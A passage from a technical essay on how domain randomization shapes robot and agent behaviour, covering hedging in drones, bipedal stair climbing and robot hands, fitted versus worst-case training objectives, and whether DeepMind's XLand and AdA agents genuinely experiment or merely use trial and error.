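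A policy trained with randomization can still be bold. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, the drone that won a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, where it beat three human world champions and reached 100 km/h. Its networks are named after their best times in seconds, rounded down. M19 and M22 trained with the same randomization ranges but finished about three seconds apart. Their rewards differed, and a maximum-speed setting was 99 for M19 and 10 for M22. In the fastest network, M16, most parameters still varied by 45% or more, but the team had cut the variation in thrust to 15%, from 40% in its predecessor M17. That change would make sense if uncertainty about thrust made speed dangerous, though M16 also had different rewards and further training.

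### Energy given up on stairs

Making walking robots more robust can increase their energy use as well as slow them down. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Siekmann, Green and colleagues taught Cassie, the two-legged robot from the earlier memory experiments, to climb stairs without cameras. They added random staircases to the training but no reward specific to stairs. On a real outdoor staircase, one trained policy succeeded in 8 of 10 ascents and all 10 descents.

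To see how this affected energy efficiency, the team measured the energy each policy used on flat ground in simulation at 1 m/s. Their measure, the *cost of transport*, is the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance covered.

| Training | Told whether stairs are near? | Cost of transport on flat ground |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground only | No | 0.38 |
| Random stairs | No | 0.46 |
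| Random stairs | Yes | 0.39 |

Stair training raised the robot's energy use on flat ground by about 21%, based on averages over five training runs. Some of the extra energy may have gone into a changed gait. After stair training, the robot lifted its feet much higher and brought them down more steeply, even where there were no stairs. As a result, a foot moved forward only 14 cm while it was low enough to hit the front of a step. Siekmann and colleagues think this safety margin prevents the robot from stubbing its toe and tripping.

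The policies in the last row received one extra bit of input, which indicated whether stairs were within a metre, and it removed nearly all the extra cost. They had trained on the same stairs as the other policies, so the others' high steps on flat ground were a hedge against stairs they couldn't detect, not a sign of bad training. Memory couldn't make this hedge unnecessary, because a blind robot gets no evidence of a staircase until its foot reaches the first step.

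The stair-trained policies fell least often at moderate speeds, and this hedge did not involve walking slowly. They fell more often at high speeds and also at low speeds, perhaps because walking slowly left them without the momentum to get past a badly placed foot.

### Tossing a block, turning a cube

OpenAI's robot hand flipped a plain block by tossing it around but turned a Rubik's cube much more deliberately. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the cube policy was avoiding accidental misalignment of the faces. Unlike a solid block, the cube has faces that a toss can knock out of line, and the hand would then have to straighten them before the next rotation.

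The amount of randomization doesn't explain the difference. The tests of the two policies' memory used ranges from the end of ADR training, and these were similar. The block weighed between 23 and 179 grams and the cube between 36 and 158. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared for both. The rewards were also the same. If wide randomization alone made the hand gentle, it should have been gentle with the block too.

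This comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the cube policy also had to rotate faces and the team doesn't report either policy's forces or speeds. A better test would lock the cube's faces in simulation, train a policy only to flip the cube, and see whether the tossing came back.

### Is caution a general trait?

The direction in which a policy hedges depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose a robot has to choose a walking speed without knowing how slippery the floor is. The best speed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 m/s, and on the nominal floor it is 2. Each m/s above the best speed costs c_fast, and each m/s below it costs c_slow. If F(v) is the probability that the best speed is below v, then the choice with the lowest average cost satisfies

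$$F(v) = \frac{c_{\text{slow}}}{c_{\text{slow}} + c_{\text{fast}}}$$

If going too fast is nine times as bad as going too slowly, the right-hand side is 0.1 and the robot should walk at 1.2 m/s. Widening the range to 0–4 m/s lowers that speed to 0.4 m/s, so more randomization makes the robot slower. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should walk at 2 m/s, as it would without randomization, however wide the range is, provided it stays centred on 2 m/s. If going too slowly is nine times as bad as going too fast, it should walk at 2.8 m/s, so randomization makes it bolder.

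Racing drones slowed down under randomization in a task where a crash lost them 10 points and ended the episode. In walking humanoids, the loss of performance from caution can be confined to one kind of movement. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) found that wide randomization ranges raised the error in forward speed from 0.20 to 0.27 m/s, which it attributes to conservative behaviour, while sideways walking and turning hardly changed. Narrow ranges gave an even larger error of 0.35 m/s.

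In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), by contrast, the policy trained and tested without randomization was slightly slower in simulation than the randomized one, at 2.6 m/s, with similar survival. A bicycle is harder to balance at low speed, so slowing down isn't obviously safer. The speed difference comes from a single training run and could be chance. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated and fell immediately.

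These results suggest that varied training doesn't make policies cautious in general. Caution seems to appear when the policy can't observe something that makes bold behaviour risky, and to take whatever form reduces that risk, such as high steps for a robot that might meet a staircase. The studies weren't designed to test this, and several changed the rewards or the task along with the randomization. A direct test would randomize one parameter at a time, predict from the consequences of mistakes which way each should push the behaviour, and then measure the behaviour in the nominal world. The same question applies to DeepMind's XLand agents, which tend to avoid disturbing objects in worlds where the goals vary too.

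### Narrower ranges, fitted to data

One way to reduce the performance lost to hedging is to remove worlds that the robot will never meet. In Rizvi and Tomar's experiments, policies did best with no randomization after at least five measurement runs on the target pendulum. Varying the mass and length by 20% around the estimate lowered the score by 18 to 35 points, and varying them by 50% lowered it by 165 to 198, where the best score was about −340. With no measurements, randomization helped only when the initial guess was far from the truth. Some of the lost points have causes other than hedging. Rizvi and Tomar note that a wide range may need more than their 75,000 training steps, and that its extremes included pendulums the motor could barely control.

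Instead of choosing between a single estimate and a hand-picked range, one can fit the whole distribution to recordings of the real robot. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that chooses the distribution p under which the recorded movements are most probable:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\big[ P_\mu(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \big]$$

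Here sᵢ is a recorded state, aᵢ the action taken in it, s′ᵢ the state that followed, and P_μ the probability of that outcome in a simulator with parameters μ. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings N grows, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters. They assume that the real robot matches one of the simulated ones exactly, and that no other distribution would produce the same movements. Ding (2021) points out in *Not Only Domain Randomization* that the second assumption can easily fail, because extra friction in a joint can offset the effect of a lighter limb.

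Earlier methods differ mainly in the data they use. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROID fits the simulator to a single human demonstration, DROPO fits the centre and spread of the ranges to recorded data, and both methods transfer better than hand-tuned uniform ranges. He and Xu describe two other methods that collect more data from the robot. SimOpt adjusts the ranges until simulated movements match real ones, and BayRn adjusts them according to how well the policy performs on the robot.

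Fitting the distribution to recordings removes protection against whatever they leave out. If the distribution shrinks to a point, training includes no variation to prepare the agent for worn parts, a new floor or an effect missing from the simulator. OpenAI centred the ranges for its 2018 block policy on measurements of the hand, and the policy did much worse after the hardware changed. The compromise that He and Xu recommend has a precedent in early work on four-legged robots, where randomization alone wasn't enough. The engineers first improved the model of the motors, then randomized only what remained uncertain.

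### Memory, extra information and later randomization

A policy with memory can stop hedging once it has evidence about its world, but it has to hedge until something informative happens. Giving the policy the hidden parameters avoids the wait. Like RMA, Ding's method compresses them into a short code that the policy acts on, but in a new world it searches for the code that best predicts some recorded movements. The method still randomizes noise and delays, which the code doesn't describe. With either method, the policy depends on the estimate being right. The single bit that saved Cassie so much energy would have to come from a sensor on a real robot, and if the sensor missed a staircase, the robot would keep taking low steps.

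If the problem is that randomization interferes with learning, introducing it later may be enough. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoid robots to imitate the style of human movement. Its teacher policy trains on flat ground for the first half of training and meets rough terrain only after that, so that it can learn the style first. This protects the quality of movement early in training, but it can't remove caution that the final terrain requires.

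### Training for the average or for the worst case

The remaining choice is what to maximize. Worst-case training replaces the usual average over worlds with the return in the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu}\; J(\pi,\mu)$$

The two objectives can give the walking robot very different speeds. Suppose its best speed is 1 m/s on the 2% of floors that are slippery and 3 m/s on all others, and that each m/s too fast still loses nine times as many points as each m/s too slow. Average-case training produces a speed of 3 m/s, which loses nothing on most floors and 18 points on a slippery one, or 0.36 on average. Worst-case training produces a speed of 1.2 m/s, which loses 1.8 points on every floor. Compared with average-case training, this cuts the loss on slippery floors to a tenth but makes the average loss five times as high. The worst-case speed also doesn't depend on how rare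 slippery floors are, so a designer who adds one implausible world to the simulator can slow the robot down everywhere.

Average-case training can therefore make agents reckless as well as cautious. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which a robot must keep its expected safety cost below a limit. One action earns more reward and satisfies the limit in training, but exceeds it in the real world. An agent trained with domain randomization chooses that action for any distribution over the simulators, even when every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. Randomization alone doesn't guarantee safety, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to build it into the objective or the constraints.

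The trade-off is better understood in linear systems with quadratic costs, the standard test case of control theory. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares three ways of using N measurements of an unknown system: treating the estimate as exact, averaging over a range around it, or preparing for the worst case within that range. With a suitably chosen range and plenty of data, averaging is close to optimal, because its excess cost shrinks at the best possible rate, as it does when the estimate is treated as exact. The proven bound on the excess cost of worst-case control also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but with a larger constant. However, worst-case control can stabilize the system with a rougher estimate, and therefore with less data.

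*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) adds that, for such linear systems, drawing many new worlds in parallel makes computing the best average-case controller efficient. Neither result covers robot hands or legged robots, where contact makes the physics far from linear. Averaging extends to these machines in principle, whereas worst-case methods quickly become difficult to compute.

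## Do agents trained on many games experiment?

Training for the average case can also make an agent reluctant to touch anything. DeepMind faced this problem in XLand, where an agent early in training had good reason to leave objects alone. By the end of training, agents that got stuck threw objects around or reshuffled them until they reached the goal, which Stooke and colleagues describe as experimentation. Whether that description is right depends on what the agents could see and how DeepMind got them past their early caution.

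### Worlds, goals and other players

An XLand world is a walled arena of tiles at different heights, with ramps between them and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Up to three players share the arena, and each can pick up objects and has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

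Goals use four relations between players, objects and coloured floors: near, on, holding and seeing. A goal can also require that a relation does not hold. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to see an opponent. In general, a goal g lists one or more options, and each option is a set of relations that must all hold at once. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when relation j of option i holds in state s, and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

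$$r_g(s) = \max_i \; \min_j \; \varphi_{ij}(s)$$

The player earns 1 at each step when all the relations in at least one option hold, and 0 at every other step. With about 200 possible relations, and three options of three relations each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind's public announcement of the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

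Objects obey similar physics in every world, the controls stay the same, and the agent's goal always arrives as a table of numbers. The announcement calls this table a text description, but a commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warns that it's easy to overestimate the achievement if you imagine the agent receiving language. Because the policy doesn't receive its reward, it has to infer from its camera image whether the goal holds.

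The hidden parameters in XLand therefore include the layout beyond the agent's view and the habits of the other players. The agent always knows the rules of its own game, so it has no reason to experiment to discover them. It could still experiment to learn what lies out of sight, what it can do with an object, or how another player will react.

### Five generations of agents

Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space teach an agent very little, because it either never reaches the goal or reaches it without trying. DeepMind therefore tested each proposed task before training an agent on it, by running the agent and a player that acted at random ten times each. The task was kept only if the agent seldom scored highly but usually beat the random player by some margin, and the random player did badly. As the agents improved, the filter let through more competitive games with stronger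 opponents, although nobody had programmed that trend.

The program trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds for the filter. Every so often it compared them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent clearly did better than another, the program replaced the weaker one with a copy of the stronger and randomly altered some of the copy's settings.

DeepMind repeated this process for five generations. The best agent of each generation became a teacher and an extra opponent for the next. For the first 4 billion steps, training pushed each student towards the actions its teacher would have taken, but only when the student had earned no reward on the previous step. The first two generations learned from a modified reward and the last three from the ordinary one.

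### Scores on unfamiliar games

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks built from games and worlds they had kept out of training. It earned some reward in 95% of them, though one rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. They examined the failures and judged those tasks impossible even for a person, mostly because the agent had to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

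Its median score was 112%, and its score at the 10th percentile was 82%. A score of 100% equals the best that a fixed set of earlier agents could achieve in the same game, so an agent can score above 100% and still be far from perfect.

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 of a possible 900 points and earned some reward in 36 of the tasks. In three of the six failures, it had to lead or herd another player. In two, it had to use objects to climb to a higher floor or to cross a wide gap. In the last, it could see a cube but had no direct route to it.

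### Reshuffling three cubes

One case study put the agent in a large open room with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes each had to be within a metre of the purple one, but more than a metre from each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle, and only a tiny fraction of the cubes' possible positions meet these conditions.

The agent first brought the cubes together. About 10 seconds in, it turned to view them when the black and yellow cubes were too close to each other, then moved them again. It kept viewing and moving the cubes until, after about 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that worked. It viewed them once more and left them alone. It had no reward signal to prompt it to stop, so either the scene looked right to it or it stopped by chance.

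Other evidence suggests that the agent can recognize success. The team recorded the network's internal activity in many test episodes and grouped similar patterns. The groups distinguished states in which the goal held from states in which it didn't, with at least 80% accuracy. DeepMind had also trained part of the network to predict which of the goal's relations currently held. In the cube episode, however, the agent's estimate of its future reward suggested that it was still uncertain after it stopped.

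It's harder to tell whether the agent learned anything from its failed attempts. A simpler rule, to move something whenever the goal doesn't seem to hold and stand still when it does, could produce the same film. An agent following that rule experiments only in the weaker sense, because it doesn't use earlier failures to choose what to try next. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the reshuffling could be a general "fallback" for problems the agent can't solve directly. One could check whether the agent repeated failed arrangements less often than chance, or whether it solved the puzzle faster than a player moving the cubes at random.

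Turning towards the cubes is probably the best candidate for an experiment in the strict sense, because it earns no reward under this goal but lets the agent see whether the arrangement works. But the agent also has to face a cube to pick it up, so a single film isn't enough to tell why it turned.

### A slab that became a ramp

In another case study, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor, in a world with no ramp. The training program never generated worlds like this. The agent moved around the raised block and began throwing objects about. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed partly on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there with its gadget. The agent's estimate of future reward rose sharply a moment later, when it had the slab in front of it and the pyramid in view beyond. It then walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

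Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a habit of "trying to increase the entropy of the environment" (stirring things up) whenever it didn't know what to do. If the second explanation is right, the slab landed in a useful place by luck and the agent's skill lay in taking advantage of it. It is harder to explain freezing the slab at the right moment as luck, unless the agent routinely freezes objects it has thrown. Seeing what it does when a slab lands somewhere useless would help to show whether it has that routine.

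DeepMind also published videos of its agents reaching the same pyramid in several other ways. It acknowledged that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but said they occurred consistently, without giving a success rate. The agent never earned any reward in six of the hand-written tasks. One of these, "Tool Use Climb 1", required it to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. That sounds very much like the task in the videos, but the paper doesn't explain how the two are related. The agent also failed in worlds where it had to build several ramps.

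### Where did the habit come from?

Under the ordinary reward, moving an object is risky for an agent that can't tell whether its goal is already met. Suppose the goal has a 30% chance of being met now and would have a 10% chance after a random move, whether or not it was met before. The agent then has a better chance of meeting its goal if it leaves the object alone. This caution is a hedge, like Cassie's high steps on flat ground.

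For the first two generations, DeepMind therefore replaced the reward rₜ with

$$\tilde r_t = |\,r_t - r_{t-1}\,|$$

The agent now earned a point whenever its goal changed from unmet to met or back. Training also ignored everything after such a change, so the agent did best by causing the next one as quickly as possible. In effect, it had to reach its goal, undo it and reach it again. With the invented numbers above, a random move has a 34% chance of changing whether the goal is met, and leaving the object alone has none.

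This goal-reversal reward, called "self reward-play", made the agents active but not very good at the games. At the end of the second generation, the chosen agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. The third generation quickly did better with the ordinary reward.

Later generations may have learned the habit of disturbing things through imitation. Students copied their teacher only when they had just gone unrewarded, so they could learn how it pursued an unmet goal without also learning to undo a goal they had already met. The agents in both case studies had also gone unrewarded.

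However, the imitation stopped after 4 billion steps, and the final generation then trained for more than 100 billion steps on the ordinary reward, which would probably have removed a habit that lowered the return. In XLand, changing the state of the world makes sense for an agent that can tell its goal is unmet. The agent is getting no reward, so it risks only time, and the training worlds contain no places where it could get trapped. For the same reason, the gripper did best to try a fast lift when a drop carried no penalty and the gripper could carry on.

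Goal reversal may therefore have made the habit possible to learn, while the ordinary reward preserved it. DeepMind tested parts of this account by retraining agents without pieces of the method. In runs from scratch, agents trained with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Agents did significantly worse as the team removed the task filter and then the components of goal reversal. With none of these aids, agents still trained on XLand's variety of games and worlds but failed to learn any meaningful policy, so variety alone did not produce the experimentation.

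These runs don't show what causes the habit, because the team measured how often the agents earned reward, not whether they reshuffled objects. An agent that has learned nothing also can't show how a competent agent would behave without goal reversal. The agents in a second set of tests were more competent, but they all began by imitating a teacher trained with goal reversal. In those tests, removing the task filter lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%, and training without copying the better agents lowered it by about 20%. A more informative test would replace goal reversal with some other aid that gets training started, then check whether the agents still reshuffle objects.

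### What would a test of information seeking need?

The XLand results attracted attention partly because the agents appeared to experiment. Alignment Newsletter's *Building agents that know how to experiment* featured them as a highlight. (Its editor worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) The title suggests that the ability was already established, but the case studies are weaker evidence than that. A film of one episode can show that an agent is capable of something in a world it hasn't trained on, but not how often the behaviour occurs or what it is for, especially when researchers chose the film because the behaviour was interesting.

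One of the hand-written tasks did require an experiment in the strict sense. The agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. That player followed the agent around because its goal was to be near the agent, but the agent couldn't see this goal. Stooke and colleagues write that the only way to succeed would be to experiment with the other player's behaviour, "which our agent does not do". After 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, the agent consistently led the other player to the floor. But it could have learned the answer during that training, so that it no longer needed to experiment during the episode.

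The original training may also have given the agents little incentive to run such experiments, because an experiment that reduced immediate reward would have had to increase reward soon afterwards. Training discounted each reward by 1% for every step of delay, so a reward about nine seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 50 seconds away counted only about 2% as much.

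A controlled test would vary whether information is useful and check whether the agent stops collecting it when it isn't. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, came close to this design. They adapted a pretrained language model to play a three-armed bandit and to find its way across a small grid with holes in it. Training rewarded only success, not exploration. Each task lasted a random number of trials before the program drew a new one, and the researchers varied the average. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and a player that knows the best actions gets 1.

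| Average trials per task | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Shrinking the memory had a similar effect. On the grid, cutting it to a quarter of its original size lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from reward alone, but disappears when tasks don't repeat or the agent can't remember. Their scores don't quite establish that it disappears. With one trial per bandit, two standard exploration methods also scored about zero, because there was no later trial in which to use what they had found. A low score can mean that the agent stopped exploring or only that exploring stopped being useful, and one has to look at the agent's choices to tell which.

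They also trained agents to value only the reward from the current trial, which gave them no incentive to gather information for later trials. This lowered the score on the grid from 0.67 to 0.41, but on the bandit the agents did about as well as before. They chose almost at random at first and settled on an arm as evidence accumulated. This resembles Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. So an agent can gather useful information without having been trained to seek it, and varied behaviour at the start of a task isn't proof that the agent is experimenting. An XLand agent throwing slabs may not be experimenting either.

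Another approach is to score the experiments themselves. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents have to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. They build scenes, and the program tells them whether each scene satisfies the rule. The study scores a scene e by its expected information gain, which in its standard form is

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(\text{rule}) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\text{rule} \mid e, y)\big]$$

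where H is the remaining uncertainty about the rule, measured in bits, and y is the program's answer. Suppose four rules are still equally likely. A scene that satisfies two of them is worth 1 bit, because either answer eliminates half. A scene that satisfies only one is worth about 0.8 bits on average, and a scene that satisfies all four is worth nothing.

By this measure, agents built on vision-language models proposed scenes that were less informative than random ones. Without the random baseline, they might have seemed to be experimenting competently. The XLand case studies have no such baseline. The measure would also give every arrangement in the cube puzzle a score of zero, because the agent already knows its goal. One would have to measure what it learns about the physical arrangement instead.

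Researchers could test whether an XLand agent seeks information by hiding the target behind one of two walls and adding a platform from which the agent can see behind both. Climbing the platform would take time and earn no reward. Trying the wrong wall would have to reduce the agent's total reward more than climbing does, because otherwise the best plan would be to guess. An agent that seeks information should climb when the target's position varies, and skip the climb when the target is visible from the start or when too little time is left to benefit. The researchers would need to record how often several separately trained agents climbed in each case, over hundreds of episodes. The agents would still know the rules of their game, unlike AdA, the later DeepMind agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which had to discover some of them.

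## What do agents do when given several attempts at a task with hidden rules?

AdA (Adaptive Agent) plays in XLand 2.0, where objects can turn into other objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent often can't see the rules, but it gets several tries at the same task and remembers the earlier ones. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", a stronger claim than DeepMind had made for its 2021 agents.

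### Rules the agent has to discover

Each rule has a condition, such as two objects touching. When the condition holds, the objects in it disappear and the objects listed in the rule appear. The program that sets up a task can hide an entire rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists. It can also hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or hide a relation. If a relation is hidden, the agent knows which objects matter but not whether they have to touch, be near each other or be in each other's line of sight.

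To build a training task, the program picks a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to get the objects it needs. It adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some *dead ends*, which are rules that use up objects and produce only irrelevant ones. Triggering a dead end can make the goal unreachable, which discourages the agent from triggering every rule it can find. In the original XLand, an agent that kept moving objects around to see what happened lost little but time.

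The damage lasts only until the trial ends, after 10 to 40 seconds, when the program resets everything except the direction the agent faces. Training episodes contained one to six trials, and AdA kept its memory from one trial to the next within an episode. At each step, AdA also received its previous reward, the time left and the number of trials left. Unlike the 2021 agents, it could tell from its reward whether it had succeeded.

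Like those agents, AdA began by imitating a teacher, but neither AdA nor its teacher trained on the goal-reversal reward or any other reward added to encourage activity. An agent can therefore learn to try things out without such a reward, at least in worlds where combining objects is often the only way to earn any reward at all.

### What several trials add

One of DeepMind's hand-written test tasks, 3 Spheres Jumbled, is simple enough to work out by hand. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, but the agent doesn't know which sphere, and it has time to reach only one per trial. In the first trial it can only guess. Its later success depends on how it uses its memory:

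| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average successes in six trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Repeats a success, otherwise guesses afresh | 33% | 56% | 70% | 4.2 |
| Repeats a success and avoids spheres that failed | 33% | 67% | 100% | 5.0 |

With one trial per episode, all three agents earn the same return, so training on this task would give an agent no reason to remember what happened. With six trials, good use of memory more than doubles the return.

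Every guess here could earn reward, so none is an experiment in the strict sense. Suppose there are four spheres, and the agent could instead use one trial, with no chance of reward in it, to find out which is right. In a one-trial episode, this would earn nothing, while a guess would succeed a quarter of the time. In a two-trial episode, finding out first would give one success, compared with an average of 0.75 for an agent that guesses and never repeats a failed guess. Over six trials, finding out first would give 5 successes and guessing would average 4.5.

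An agent with several trials can benefit from giving up one trial's entire reward for information it can use in later ones. With only one attempt, an agent whose experiment hit a dead end would have no chance to use what it learned. AdA's training weakened this incentive to experiment because it discounted later rewards, and the discounting continued across the breaks between trials.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

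In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Under two hidden rules, one combination of objects creates the cube and another destroys objects that the agent needs to make it. The terrain limits what the agent can see and has drops that it can't climb back up.

In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations until it comes across the solution or runs into the dead end. Once it has made the cube, it collects the right objects more efficiently in later trials. The team tested it with eight trials, two more than it ever had in training. By the eighth, it earned nearly as much reward as a copy of AdA that had trained further on the hand-written test tasks.

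Some of AdA's improvement may come from learning the terrain rather than the hidden rules. Reward accumulates for as long as the agent holds the cube, so finding a shorter route also raises the score. We therefore can't tell from a rising score how much AdA learned about each.

### How widely did AdA improve?

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the generator used in training. It improved with more trials on over 80% of them, and the second trial helped most. Its first-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on one-trial episodes, so learning to use several trials did not make it worse at the first. Another version, trained on both solo and cooperative two-player tasks, improved on almost 90% of its test tasks. In one of these tasks, two copies of the agent learned to pass objects to each other over a wall.

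For comparison with AdA, 100 people attempted 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Because people remember earlier episodes, each person attempted each task in only one episode, which had one, two, three, five or eight trials. The median score rose with the number of trials for both the people and AdA. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as the people, especially over the first few trials.

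The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also plotted each group's scores relative to its own maximum. This corrects for the lag if it lowered every score by the same proportion, but not if it also made it harder to learn from each trial. The comparison also covers only the time spent on the test tasks, and AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of game time.

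People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. A successful demonstration by a person didn't help AdA, and the copy with extra training on the hand-written tasks also failed. More trials would probably not have been enough, because AdA seems not to have learned to use one object to move another. With all the rules visible, AdA could solve Small Workstation, an assembly task, but people couldn't, probably because the objects were so hard to handle.

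### Which parts of the training mattered?

AdA's transformer memory performed best among networks of equal size. An ordinary recurrent network did not adapt in these tasks, but adding an attention mechanism, which let it access individual stored moments, recovered most of the transformer's performance. The recurrent network compared with LocoFormer had a similar weakness.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. An agent trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random did much worse than one whose tasks first passed through a filter like the one used in 2021. Prioritized level replay did better still, particularly when the agent had many trials. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks in which the agent predicts its own future reward least accurately, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. DeepMind measured this prediction error only in the last trial, since a large error in the first may just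 mean that the agent is still exploring.

To test the effect of variety, the team compared agents trained on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, built from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. The larger had 25 billion, built from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, with the clearest gain on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of two networks benefited more. The larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

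Tasks need to be varied as well as numerous. When the team replaced the varied terrain with one empty room but kept the number of tasks about the same, making the network larger eventually lowered its scores. In varied terrain, scores kept rising beyond that network size. But the two sets of agents had different teachers, which could explain part of the difference.

The number of training trials also limited how long AdA kept learning. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials and given a longer memory kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play. All these comparisons used one training run per condition, but five runs of a smaller AdA gave very similar scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

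### Is the exploration "hypothesis-driven"?

An agent that tests hypotheses would consider several possible rules, choose a combination that helps distinguish them, and use the result to revise its expectations about combinations it hasn't tried. An agent that uses systematic trial and error only needs to remember what it has tried and what worked. Wrong Pair Disappears is a poor test of which kind an agent is, because it has only two hidden rules and both kinds could produce the same video.

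The best evidence that AdA's exploration depends on what it knows comes from a test in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The copy with extra training gave a demonstration by taking control for the first trial, while AdA received the usual observations. When the solution involved one or two rules, AdA normally tried various objects to find the right rule, but after a demonstration it triggered that rule immediately. With three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. So AdA can stop exploring when it no longer needs the information, which a fixed habit of disturbing objects would not explain, although an agent that just repeated whatever had earned reward would also stop.

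A second test counts against the stronger description. AdA knows how many trials remain, and information is worth more in the first of eight trials than in a single trial because later trials can use it. If AdA sacrificed reward for information, its first-trial score should sometimes have been lower in the longer episodes, but the scores were almost identical. The team suggests that the best way to play the first trial of these tasks may be the same however many trials follow, as it is with three spheres. Alternatively, training may have taught AdA to favor immediate reward, because the training objective discounted later rewards and counted reward from every trial instead of only the last.

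Neither explanation requires AdA to plan experiments. Rentschler and Roberts found that their bandit agents explored about as well when trained only for the current trial's reward. AdA could likewise try whatever seems most likely to work and remember the outcome. Doing that from camera images in a 3D world, with rules it has never encountered, is still an achievement, but I would call it systematic trial and error until someone shows that AdA plans its experiments.

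The three-sphere task suggests one way to check whether an agent learns from its failures. If it can reach the spheres reliably, an agent that rules out failed choices should always succeed by the third trial, while one that remembers only successes would do so 70% of the time. To test whether agents also form hypotheses, researchers could use a hidden rule that lets any two objects of the same colour combine. After combining two yellow objects, an agent that had inferred the rule should try two black ones before a mixed pair.

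### Does more varied training make adaptation slower?

An agent trained on only a few tasks can adapt by working out which of them it is facing. An agent trained on more tasks has more possibilities to rule out, so even an ideal learner may need longer. Identifying one of 100 equally likely tasks takes about 6.6 bits of information, and identifying one of 128,000 takes about 17.

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used worlds defined by random tables that set the consequences of each action in each of 16 states. They trained each network on 128,000 recorded sequences, drawn from as few as 100 tasks or as many as 128,000, then measured how much its predictions of the best action improved as it gained experience of a task. An 80% gain means that the network's prediction error had fallen by 80% since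 the start of the task.

| Training tasks | Largest gain, familiar tasks | Steps to 80% gain, familiar tasks | Largest gain, new tasks | Steps to 80% gain, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 880 | 17.9% | never |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | not reached | 38.0% | never |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 2,400 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | 5,200 | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

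Training on more tasks made adaptation to familiar tasks about six times slower, but the network trained on only 100 tasks hardly adapted to new ones. Wang and colleagues call the longer adaptation "a tax to pay for generalization scope". Increasing the number of training tasks from 10,000 to 128,000 also slowed adaptation to new tasks and barely increased the largest gain. This comparison is less certain because the network trained on the most tasks may still have been improving when training ended.

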